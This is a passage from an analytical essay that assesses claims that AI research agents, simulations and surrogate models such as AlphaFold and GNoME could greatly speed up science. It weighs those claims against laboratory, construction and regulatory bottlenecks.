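The larger numbers are also less reliable than they look. The one for the encyclopaedia article comes from comparing the eight minutes that a system called PaperQA2 needed with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors say they spend. The one for the computational study comes from comparing about 8 hours of computing by a system called BioResearcher with 7 to 14 weeks of human time. The factor is 150 to 300 only if those weeks include nights and weekends. With a 40-hour week, it is 35 to 70. Both ways of counting are legitimate, since a machine can work at night, but only the second measures how fast it works.

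Hebenstreit and colleagues think that current AI could make biomedical research about twice as fast overall. They allow that future systems might speed up mental tasks by up to 100 times and physical tasks by up to 25 times. The eight senior researchers they interviewed found strong acceleration plausible for writing and publishing papers, but were sceptical of it for designing and running experiments.

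### Six months of research in one run

According to *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), outside scientists who collaborated with the American company Edison Scientific judged that one run of its Kosmos system did the equivalent of six months of their own research.

A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective and a cleaned dataset of up to about five gigabytes. Kosmos then works in cycles, launching up to ten agents in each. Some agents search the literature while others write and run code to analyse the data. Summaries of their results go into a shared record, which Kosmos uses to choose the tasks for the next cycle. A run lasts up to 12 hours, during which Kosmos reads an average of 1,500 papers and executes an average of 42,000 lines of code. Each run ends with three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or a piece of code.

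Mitchener and colleagues measured the compressed time in two ways. First they counted what Kosmos had done and assumed that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for a data analysis. In an average run, Kosmos read 1,500 papers and did 166 analyses, which would take an expert 375 hours and 332 hours, or 4.1 months in total at 174 working hours a month. Every analysis adds two hours to this estimate, regardless of its quality.

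They also asked academic groups how long it would have taken to reach the same findings. The average over seven runs was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of about two and a half months. This measure takes the value of the work into account, but the groups estimated the time rather than measuring it.

If a run takes the full 12 hours, the two figures correspond to speed factors of about 59 and 89 in working hours. Most of the speed-up comes from having about ten agents work at the same time. A run of 20 cycles launches about 200 agents, or ten per cycle, and each cycle lasts 36 minutes. By the first method, the average agent does three and a half hours of human work per cycle, so it is only about six times faster than a person. The longest chain of dependent steps is then roughly 20 steps of three and a half hours each, which one person could do in about two working weeks.

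Longer runs also brought less than proportional gains in estimated research time, which roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20.

The months of work don't include collecting the data. In one run, Kosmos analysed the brain chemistry of 17 mice to find out why cooling protects the brain from injury. It singled out the same metabolic process as the human researchers, whose analysis was unpublished at the time. Kosmos received the measurements as a file, but before the researchers could make any, they had to inject the mice with a virus and wait at least three weeks for it to take effect.

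### How much of it was right

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked experts to check them without seeing the code or citations behind them. The experts found 79.4 per cent accurate overall. Accuracy was 85.5 per cent for statements from data analysis and 82.1 per cent for statements from the literature, but only 57.9 per cent for statements that combined results into an interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues think the interpretations were probably less accurate because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

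This weakness is serious because readers want interpretation most from a research report. Each report makes about 25 claims, so a run produces 75 to 100. At the same overall error rate, 15 to 20 of those would be wrong, with nothing to show which ones. Mitchener and colleagues say that finding the valuable discoveries takes experts a lot of time and that no automated method can do it reliably. Neither estimate of the months saved subtracts the time experts spend on this.

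Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, independently audited Kosmos. They compared three of its hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation with results from randomly chosen genes in the same data.

Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps protect against cancer. Nusrat and Nusrat could test this on only four cell lines, and they found a weak correlation in the opposite direction. About three quarters of random gene sets produced a correlation at least as strong, so they rejected the hypothesis. A set of 12 genes that Kosmos proposed for predicting the return of prostate cancer outperformed most random sets on one measure but was unremarkable on another.

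The third hypothesis was that two genes might predict how strongly breast cancer cells respond. One did no better than chance. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 with the response, which only 0.39 per cent of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count this as a well-supported discovery. I would be more careful, because at that rate 39 out of 10,000 genes would do as well, and the test doesn't account for how many genes Kosmos may have looked at before it chose this one. The audit also used the same data as Kosmos, so CDO1 still needs to be tested on new cells.

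### Hypotheses in two days

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's Co-Scientist divides the work of generating hypotheses among agents. A scientist states a research goal and any constraints in ordinary language, and a supervisor agent allocates computing power to the other agents. Some agents propose, criticise and refine hypotheses, and a ranking agent uses Elo ratings, as in chess, to score the hypotheses that win debates.

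Co-Scientist's proposals got higher ratings as it spent more time on a problem, but it assigned those ratings itself. Experts compared its proposals with those of three ordinary language models on 11 research goals and gave Co-Scientist the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would average 2.5, so their preference was slight.

The laboratory tests are better evidence. Gottweis and colleagues asked the system for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed 30 of the top-ranked suggestions, and the team tested five, of which three inhibited the cancer cells. In a harder test, the system had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three of its proposals, and one, KIRA6, worked. It acted on one type of leukaemia cell at an eighteenth of the dose needed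 for the non-cancerous comparison cells, but two other types needed a higher dose than the comparison cells did. Measuring the system's contribution would require testing drugs that experts had chosen without it.

The claim about compressed time comes from a different problem. Researchers had discovered how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between many species of bacteria, but had not yet published the answer. Given the question and a little background, Co-Scientist took two days to produce the same explanation, that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses, and ranked it first among its hypotheses. That is impressive, but the human study also included the experiments that confirmed the explanation, and the people who posed the question already knew it had a good answer.

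Mitchener and colleagues note that the Virtual Lab, another team of agents, designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that neutralise the virus that causes COVID-19. Hebenstreit and colleagues mention the claim that this took a fraction of the time human researchers would have needed, but they don't say how many times faster it was.

### Speed and the length of a task

A system can be very fast at short tasks and still fail at long ones. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task they can manage. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

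In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both from the AI company Anthropic. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

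Sixteen hours is two working days, and a model that succeeds half the time is unreliable on longer projects. If a project consists of ten such tasks in a row and the model has an even chance at each, it gets all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. If something reliably detects each failure, the model can repeat the failed task. Provided each attempt has the same even chance, the ten tasks then take about 20 attempts in total, which a fast system can easily manage. How well artificial researchers handle long projects therefore depends a great deal on whether they can tell when they have gone wrong.

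### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this on real research questions. They gave an agent the central question of each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' work.

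One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model is used to. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. It could delegate work to other agents and ask AI reviewers for feedback.

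The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

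The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own early ideas. But the agents tested these on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

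The AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither agent started over with a new approach.

Lack of time was not the problem, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. If everything had run a hundred times faster, the same two papers would have been ready in about an hour and a half.

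Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and different supporting software. This agent found a realistic dataset, which the earlier one had hardly used. But it spent its whole budget in just over two days and again produced no novel contribution.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model and plan to repeat the work with newer ones, so the result may not hold for long.

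AI systems have done much better on large projects when software can check the result. Genewein and colleagues list a 500,000-line program that AI translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. Lean rejects a faulty proof automatically, so a system can fail many times and still arrive at a correct one. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had only AI reviewers to rely on. Those reviewers rejected both papers, but both were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

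## Replacing experiments with computation

Lean can check a proof because everything that makes the proof right or wrong is in its text, but checking a drug or an alloy usually takes an experiment. Computers can compress a century of research into hours only if they can work out the results of most experiments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect high-quality simulations to often replace physical experiments in synthetic biology, biochemistry, materials science, robotics, pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs and clears a drug) and even the social sciences. Whether they can depends on how accurate and how fast the simulations are, and at the scale of atoms, more accurate simulations usually take much longer.

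### What a simulation needs

A simulation needs known laws, data about the starting state, enough computing power and a way to check the result against reality. It fails differently depending on which of these is missing.

A computer can only apply laws that somebody has given it. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about four degrees above absolute zero and found that its electrical resistance vanished. No simulation based on the physics of 1910 would have shown this, because superconductivity depends on quantum mechanics, which physicists had not worked out yet.

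Incomplete starting data limit how far ahead meteorologists can forecast the weather. They know the equations for moving air, but they can't measure the wind and temperature everywhere. Small errors in the starting state grow, and after about two weeks a forecast of a particular day's weather is little better than the seasonal average. A faster computer would extend that limit very little.

If computing power runs short, people simulate fewer atoms or a shorter period, or use less accurate physical laws. The result then describes something other than the system they wanted to study.

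The need to check simulations against experiments is clearest when their results are surprising. MIT Technology Review's *Nanotech's Super Models* (2001) describes how James Evans and his colleagues at Iowa State University simulated the atom-by-atom growth of a silver film. Researchers believed that films grown at lower temperatures would be rougher. In the simulation, this held down to 200 kelvin (about −73 °C), but films grown at still lower temperatures were smoother. Evans's team published the prediction in 1999, and experimenters saw the same thing in real silver a year later. This is good evidence that simulation can discover unexpected behavior, but until the experiment, nobody could be sure whether the result reflected how silver behaves or a mistake in the model.

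### The cost of accuracy

In principle, chemists can calculate how a molecule behaves by solving the Schrödinger equation for its electrons. But when there are several electrons, the solution can't be written as an exact formula, because each electron repels all the others. Chemists therefore use approximations, and the computation needed for the more accurate ones grows very quickly with the size of the molecule.

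*Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (Gundlach, Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) compares the standard methods. It measures the size of a problem by N, the number of mathematical functions, called basis functions, used to describe where the electrons are. For a fixed level of detail, N grows roughly in proportion to the number of electrons.

- Density functional theory (DFT) works with the overall density of electrons instead of following each one. Its cost grows as N³.
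- Hartree–Fock treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others. Its cost grows as N⁴.
- CCSD(T), which chemists often call the gold standard, corrects for the way electrons avoid one another. Its cost grows as N⁷.
- Full configuration interaction, the most accurate method, considers every arrangement of the electrons among the available states. Its cost grows roughly as 4ᴺ.

If computing time grows as N to the power k, a computer that is F times faster can handle a molecule F^(1/k) times larger in the same time. The last column of the table gives this factor for a computer a million times faster than today's.

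| Method | Cost of doubling the molecule | What a millionfold faster computer allows |
|---|---|---|
| DFT | 8 times | a molecule 100 times larger |
| Hartree–Fock | 16 times | a molecule 32 times larger |
| CCSD(T) | 128 times | a molecule 7 times larger |
| Full configuration interaction | about a trillion times, going from 20 to 40 basis functions | about 10 more basis functions |

A reasonably accurate description of a single water molecule already takes a few dozen basis functions, so ten more is almost nothing. *Hybrid HPC-Quantum Simulations* (2026) reports that tripling the size of a system multiplies the computation CCSD(T) needs by 2,187, and describes the method as unusable for crystals, which take hundreds or thousands of electrons to simulate. Gundlach and colleagues point out that chemists have variants of many of these methods that need less computation, so the exponents aren't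 fixed. But each variant relies on a further approximation that has to hold for the molecule in question.

Most simulations of materials therefore use DFT. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact form of one of its terms, the exchange–correlation functional. Chemists have to approximate it, which introduces errors that a faster computer can't correct. They have invented many approximations, and which one works best depends on the problem.

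Machine learning may help supply the missing term. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025) describes Skala, a neural network that does this after training on results from methods that require more computation. It was more accurate than leading conventional versions of the term on a wide range of molecules, without the usual increase in computation. Microsoft claims in *Breaking bonds, breaking ground* that Skala is accurate enough to predict experimental outcomes reliably, though only for the kinds of chemistry represented in its training data.

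Quantum computers could eventually help too, since they use the same quantum laws that govern electrons. Gundlach and colleagues forecast that quantum computers will become cheaper for full configuration interaction in about 2032 and for CCSD(T) in about 2036. They expect ordinary computers to remain better for larger molecules and less demanding methods for at least a couple of decades. These dates depend on continued progress in quantum hardware.

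### A femtosecond at a time

The methods above mostly calculate the energy of a molecule in a fixed shape. To find out how a protein folds or how a drug detaches from its target, researchers have to follow the atoms as they move, which they do with molecular dynamics. As *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) describes, the computer treats each atom as a point, calculates the force on it from the positions of the others, moves all the atoms a tiny distance and repeats the process.

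Each step covers only a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). The steps must be this short because the bonds between atoms vibrate, and a bond to a hydrogen atom completes a vibration in about ten femtoseconds. If a step lasted that long, the atoms would overshoot, the forces on them would become enormous and the simulated molecule would fly apart. *Toward Generalizable Surrogate Models for Molecular Dynamics via Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives the usual range as one to five femtoseconds. At one femtosecond per step, simulating a single second takes a million billion steps, and each step needs the result of the one before.

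The fastest published speeds for large biological systems come from Anton 3, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research built for this one task. Shaw, Adams and colleagues (2021) report that it simulates a million atoms at more than 100 microseconds a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, and

86,400 s / 0.0001 s = 864,000,000

so the simulation runs about 860 million times slower than reality. For smaller systems Anton 3 is a few times faster. Cerebras (2024), a chip company, claims to have beaten it by 20 per cent in steps per second, with 1.1 million, but only for materials and not for biological molecules.

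| Simulation | Simulated time per day | Times slower than reality |
|---|---|---|
| Anton 3, a million atoms | 100 microseconds | 860 million |
| Cerebras, assuming 1-femtosecond steps | 95 microseconds | 910 million |
| Near-quantum accuracy on a supercomputer | 149 nanoseconds | 580 billion |
| General-purpose supercomputers, assuming 1-femtosecond steps | 86 nanoseconds | 1 trillion |

The third row comes from *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (2024), which uses neural networks to calculate the forces more accurately than the simple formulas in Anton 3. The fourth comes from *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025), which tested a widely used program on the world's largest machines. The program reached about 1,000 steps a second with simple force formulas, whatever the size of the system. With a more elaborate formula that allows chemical reactions, no machine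 exceeded 100 steps a second. Adding processors lets researchers simulate more atoms, but beyond a certain point it doesn't let them simulate a longer time.

A faithful simulation can therefore be much slower than the experiment it replaces. Anton 3 takes ten days to simulate a protein that folds in a millisecond. At that rate, simulating a drug that takes one second to separate from its target would take 27 years. A real experiment also takes time to prepare. If preparing and running one takes three weeks, Anton 3 could simulate about two milliseconds in that time, so it is faster only if the process of interest is shorter than that. If the three weeks are spent waiting for a biological process, as with the mice in the Kosmos example, simulating those three weeks for just a million atoms, a minute fraction of a single cell, would take about 50 million years.

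Better hardware will reduce these figures but is unlikely to eliminate them. A computer simulating one-femtosecond steps would have to finish each step in a femtosecond to run as fast as the real process. Light travels only 0.3 micrometres in that time, so a signal couldn't cross a chip before the step ended.

Researchers can sometimes replace one long simulation with many short ones. A molecule often stays in one shape for a long time and then jumps quickly to another. If the jump is equally likely at any moment, the first jump among a thousand simulated copies should happen about a thousand times sooner than in a single copy. Folding@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers, works this way. The method helps less when a process involves many jumps in sequence, or when nobody knows which shapes to start from.

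Researchers also have to queue for the machines. A 64-node version of Anton 3 is available to academic researchers in the United States. According to the National Academies' *Proposal Evaluation for Allocation of Supercomputing Time* (2026), 60 groups asked for a total of about 483 days on it, but only 330 were available. No group could have more than 9.1 days. A committee chose among the proposals in December 2025, and the computing time began the following April.

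### Surrogate models

A surrogate model avoids this delay by predicting the result without going through the steps. Researchers run the slow simulation or experiment many times and train a neural network on the results. The network can then estimate the result for a new case in seconds.

*Transferable Generative Models Bridge Femtosecond to Nanosecond Time-Step Molecular Dynamics* (Viguera Diez, Schreiner and Olsson, 2025) presents TITO, a surrogate for the motion of molecules. The researchers trained it on ordinary simulations of small organic molecules and of peptides made of four amino acids each. Given the current position of every atom, TITO generates a plausible set of positions for a chosen later time, skipping the femtosecond steps in between. It was up to 15,000 times faster than ordinary simulation.

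TITO was accurate for new molecules about the same size as those it was trained on. It found a stable shape of one small molecule that a conventional simulation of 36.5 nanoseconds had missed. Much longer conventional simulations confirmed that the shape was real and that TITO's estimate of how long the molecule takes to reach it was the right order of magnitude. So a surrogate can sometimes give correct results over much longer times than its training data cover.

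TITO did less well on larger molecules. It could not handle peptides of more than five units until the team added a correction from polymer physics. With the correction it was roughly right, but the longest peptides, of eight units, gradually became too compact, their energy drifted downwards and long runs became unstable. Proteins typically have hundreds of units. Even a 15,000-fold speed-up over Anton 3 would leave the simulation almost 60,000 times slower than reality.

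*Are Neural Scaling Laws Leading Quantum Chemistry Astray?* (Lee and Dieng, 2025) reports more worrying results from a test of whether training on more data teaches a network the underlying physics. Lee and Dieng trained networks of several sizes on up to hundreds of thousands of stable molecules. More data steadily reduced the errors on similar molecules that the networks had not seen. They then had the networks predict the energy of a hydrogen molecule, the simplest molecule, as its two atoms move apart. The networks got even the general shape of the energy curve wrong, and neither more data nor larger networks helped. The predictions began to look roughly right only when the training data included stretched and compressed molecules.

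Lee and Dieng also tested five of the best publicly available models. Four of them had trained on more than 100 million DFT calculations, including some of molecules coming apart. Those calculations took at least six billion processor-hours. These models also made serious errors on simple two-atom molecules. They couldn't reproduce the repulsion between two bare protons, which follows from a formula students learn at school.

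The models' failure on two bare protons matters because they had scored very well on standard tests, which did not reveal the problem. The case itself is of little use to chemists, and the model builders could easily add the formula for it. But new technology often involves materials and conditions that nobody has studied, where researchers have the least reason to trust a surrogate.

Researchers can extend a surrogate beyond its original data by running new calculations where its predictions seem doubtful and then retraining it. Surrogates are also getting faster. *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (2026) presents learned models of atomic forces that are meant to run as fast as the simple formulas they replace. These models make each step more accurate, but a simulation must still take its femtosecond steps one after another.

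### AlphaFold

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the most successful surrogate so far. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It does this by comparing the sequence with related ones from other species, instead of simulating the folding in femtosecond steps. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold combines such clues with patterns it has learned from known structures.

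In 2020 AlphaFold took part in CASP, a contest in which entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. It typically placed the protein's backbone to within about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method was off by almost three. DeepMind has since released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match what AlphaFold produced in one year. They caution that AlphaFold mainly predicts a protein's final shape, and doesn't explain why the protein folds that way or fully predict what it does in the body. They add that experiments can also show details that matter for drugs, such as other molecules attached to the protein. But they think AlphaFold's biggest contributions are probably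 still to come.

The 80-year estimate is hard to reconcile with the pace of experimental work. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, grows by roughly 15,000 entries a year. At that pace, 200 million structures would take over 13,000 years. To reach that number in 80 years, experimenters would have to increase their annual output by a little over 9 per cent every year. Completing 300 billion hours of work in 80 years would take almost two million people working full time, equal to about a fifth of the world's researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't explain how they arrived at their figures, which are best read as a rough indication that the saving was enormous.

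Experimenters also wouldn't have measured all those proteins, because most belong to organisms that few people study, and experimenters choose the structures they need most. A prediction may save months or years for a biologist who wants that structure, but 200 million predictions don't save the work of 200 million experiments. If the estimate is right, AlphaFold worked 80 times faster than experimenters at one step of biological research, far below the 36,525 times needed to compress a century into a day. Drugs developed using its predictions still have to go through clinical trials.

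AlphaFold also needed a lot of experiments before it could replace any. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had collected over half a century and stored in a common format. It also used related sequences produced by evolution, and CASP had given the field a clear measure of success since 1994. Few other fields have so much consistent data about a problem with such a well-defined answer. Artificial researchers could quickly build a surrogate in any field with such data, but in other fields somebody would first have to make the measurements.

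### The materials of 2023

In November 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that they had used a system called GNoME to discover 2.2 million crystal structures. DeepMind described this as equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

GNoME uses neural networks to pick out promising crystals from a huge number of candidates. Density functional theory (DFT) calculations then check their energy, and the results go back into the training data. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by rearranging into a mixture of other known crystals. GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with previously known ones, and about 381,000 remained stable when the team also compared the new crystals with one another. Experimenters elsewhere had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

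In the same issue, a team at Berkeley reported that an automated laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The targets came from computed databases, so the result appeared to confirm that computers could predict new materials that people could then make.

Chemists criticized both claims. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the GNoME list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the Berkeley results and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds that the Berkeley team had misidentified.

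The misidentification arose because the calculations assumed a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, with each element in its own place. In a real furnace, similar elements often swap places at random. The computer then predicts a new, ordered compound when the furnace produces a disordered one that chemists have known for years. Precise construction, which Drexler hoped would reduce the need for experiments, can't help with materials made by heating powders.

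Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the Berkeley project, accepted that human experts could analyse the X-ray data better, but he stood by the demonstration. Chemists disagree about how many of the 381,000 crystals are new and whether anyone can make them or would want to, not about whether GNoME did its calculations correctly. Only experiments can settle these questions. Until they do, DeepMind's figure of 800 years measures the number of candidates, which is a poor measure of knowledge. A list of candidates can still save a great deal of time if it directs experimenters to the right few, but the critics found that this list did little to identify them.

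### Fewer wings in the tunnel

Airliner designers have been replacing experiments with computation for much longer. They use computational fluid dynamics (CFD) to calculate how air flows around a wing, and they have decades of wind-tunnel and flight data to check the results against.

In a submission to the US Senate, Boeing reported testing 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767 in 1980 and 11 for the 787 about 25 years later, a reduction of 86 per cent. The 11 wings took fewer people and less time to design, and the tunnel results matched the calculations. Before the tests, Boeing (2003) had said that it would probably need no more than a dozen wings. A chart from Boeing (2008) shows the number of CFD runs growing 60-fold as wind-tunnel testing declined, so engineers considered far more designs than they could have built.

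Computation has some advantages over wind tunnels. A tunnel usually holds a small model, so engineers have to extrapolate the results to a full-sized aircraft. OLCF's *Boeing Uses Jaguar to Validate Aircraft Modeling Applications* (2011) describes how Boeing simulated a full-scale aircraft on Jaguar, then one of the world's fastest supercomputers. A calculation of steady flow around a wing set up for take-off or landing could take as little as two to four hours.

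The remaining tests are mostly in areas where the calculations are least reliable. Boeing told the Senate that it still couldn't simulate some flight conditions very well. One problem is flutter, in which the air and a bending wing reinforce each other's movements until the wing may break. Boeing (2009) listed the obstacles as constantly changing flow, long calculations, few validated methods and little experimental data for validating more. Because of this lack of data, engineers need to do more flutter testing before they can reduce it. Aerocontact's *Boeing begins 777X high speed wind tunnel tests* reports that Boeing later tested the 777X in wind tunnels too, partly to check its CFD predictions.

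Cutting wing tests by a factor of seven didn't bring the whole aircraft into service sooner. The 767 entered service in 1982, a little over four years after Boeing launched the programme. The 787 took seven and a half years, from 2004 to 2011, largely because of trouble with suppliers and with assembling its new composite structure. The 787 was more ambitious, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it shows how little of the total time depended on testing wings.

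### Weapons without test explosions

The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in September 1992, after conducting 1,054 of them. For more than thirty years afterwards, its weapons laboratories assessed the ageing stockpile every year without a new explosion. To make this possible, the government paid for a series of the world's fastest computers. The latest, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, performed 1.7 billion billion calculations a second when it ranked first in the world in 2024.

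This is probably the most impressive case of relying on simulation where a full test isn't allowed. But simulation replaced only the final test, and the laboratories kept doing many smaller experiments. They take weapons apart to inspect them, and they use conventional explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. To find out how plutonium ages, they made samples that age faster than normal. An independent review in 2006 concluded that the plutonium cores of most weapons should last at least a century.

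The laboratories also had the records of those 1,054 explosions, and mostly used their programs to study weapons similar to ones that had worked. Even the W93, a new American warhead, is to use a nuclear design based on tested ones. This work is meant to preserve old technology, so it provides little evidence of how well simulation would guide the development of something new.

The same laboratory did try something new with the National Ignition Facility, completed in 2009. Its lasers compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until the atoms fuse. Simulations had predicted that the fuel would ignite, meaning that the fusion reaction would heat itself, and the laboratory planned to achieve this by the end of September 2012. It failed, and many of the early shots released far less energy than the simulations had predicted. Ignition came in December 2022, after ten more years of experiments and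 improvements to the capsules, lasers and simulations. The laboratory had some of the world's best computers and most experienced modellers, but it still needed experiments to find out what its simulations had left out or got wrong.

### Computational irreducibility

Surrogates work only if there is a shortcut to the answer. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, argued in the 1980s, and at length in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), that many systems have no such shortcut. He calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its result with substantially less computation than going through every step.

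His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of cells that are black or white and change together at every step. The rule considers each cell and its two neighbours. A cell becomes black if exactly one of these conditions is true:

1. The cell to its left is black.
2. The cell itself or the cell to its right is black, or both are.

Starting from a single black cell, the cellular automaton Rule 30 produces a pattern so irregular that its central column looks random. No one has found a general way to compute the central cell's colour after a billion steps that is much better than running them all. Stephen Wolfram suspects that none exists, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling a precise version of the question.

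If a physical process is irreducible, even a superintelligent researcher can't work out its exact outcome without running it, either in the world or in a computer. An experiment has the advantage of speed, because a real molecule moves hundreds of millions of times faster than Anton 3 can simulate its motion.

But irreducibility limits how few steps a calculation can take, not how fast a computer performs them. Meteorologists can calculate tomorrow's weather in a few hours because their programs approximate the air as large blocks instead of tracking individual molecules. Irreducibility applies only to exact results, which engineers rarely need. To design a boiler, for example, they need the pressure of the steam, which they can calculate from a short formula without tracking any molecules.

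Wolfram describes pockets of reducibility, which are aspects of an irreducible system that people can predict with much less work. AlphaFold shows that such shortcuts can exist even where researchers had spent decades looking for them. It predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the protein folds. Nobody has proved that folding, or most other processes that interest engineers, is irreducible in Wolfram's sense. His idea therefore rules out a universal shortcut, but researchers can't use it to tell whether a particular experiment has one. They have to find that out case by case, and AlphaFold's designers needed 170,000 measured structures to do it.

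## Experiments, construction and waiting that remain

When no one has found a shortcut for an experiment, researchers still have to grow cells, heat powders or wait to see whether patients get better. Some of these delays are due to chemistry and biology, and others to decisions that people could change.

### What sets the pace

| What sets the pace | Example | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and ageing | *E. coli* bacteria dividing once | 20 minutes |
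| | human cells in a dish dividing once | about a day |
| | one generation of mice | about 10 weeks |
| | a cancer-risk study in rats | 2 years |
| Chemistry and mechanics | heating a ceramic powder until it fuses | 2–6 hours |
| | concrete reaching its rated strength | 28 days |
| | the design life of power-station steel | 100,000 hours |
| Building | a batch of advanced chips | about 3 months |
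| | a chip factory | 19–38 months |
| | the Large Hadron Collider, from approval to first beam | almost 14 years |
| Rules and consent | the US regulator's wait before a drug's first human trial | 30 days |
| | a standard US review of a new drug | about a year |

Work with living things is the hardest to speed up. A laboratory can grow a thousand cultures as quickly as one, but it can't grow successive generations at the same time. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started growing *E. coli* in 12 flasks, where the bacteria go through six or seven generations a day. After about 15 years and more than 30,000 generations, the bacteria in one flask evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. His team later found that this ability depended on earlier mutations. More flasks would have improved the odds of each mutation, but the later ones would still have had to wait for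 the earlier ones.

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked biomedical researchers what had limited their own projects, which took six years on average. One had to wait three months after a treatment to look for an effect, and no instrument can shorten that wait. A larger team of nurses could take blood from 200 people in a day, although another researcher thought that this step also needs a fixed amount of time.

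Chemical and mechanical processes are easier to speed up, since many go faster under heat and pressure. One automated laboratory described in the same review cut the time for fusing powders from hours to ten minutes. Engineers can't wait 11 years to find out whether a steel will last 100,000 hours, so they test it at a higher temperature or under a heavier load and extrapolate. This method overestimated the strength of some high-chromium steels, because slow changes inside the metal had barely begun when the tests ended.

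Construction times vary a lot even when the technology is the same. Exyte, a company that builds chip factories, estimates that building one takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Permits and working hours explain much of the difference. Elon Musk's company xAI says it turned an empty factory into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. New scientific instruments usually take longer, because their builders often need components that nobody has made before and must get each one working before assembling the instrument.

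People could abolish the delays in the last group by agreeing to. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists approvals for research on people, animals and dangerous microbes, along with legal agreements for sharing data and materials, and says that they all take many months. But some of these delays have good reasons. In Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025), the pharmacologist David Siderovski describes the ten years of drug development as a deliberate bottleneck that keeps drugs safe and effective. Trials also need volunteers, and faster software can't increase the number of patients with a rare disease. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says that the supply of volunteers is limited and that trouble recruiting and keeping them often delays trials or ends them early.

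### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories are designed to reduce the time spent handling experiments and the delays between them. Software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out and instruments measure the result. The software then updates a statistical model of what works and uses it to choose the next experiment, usually with conditions that look promising or would reduce the model's uncertainty.

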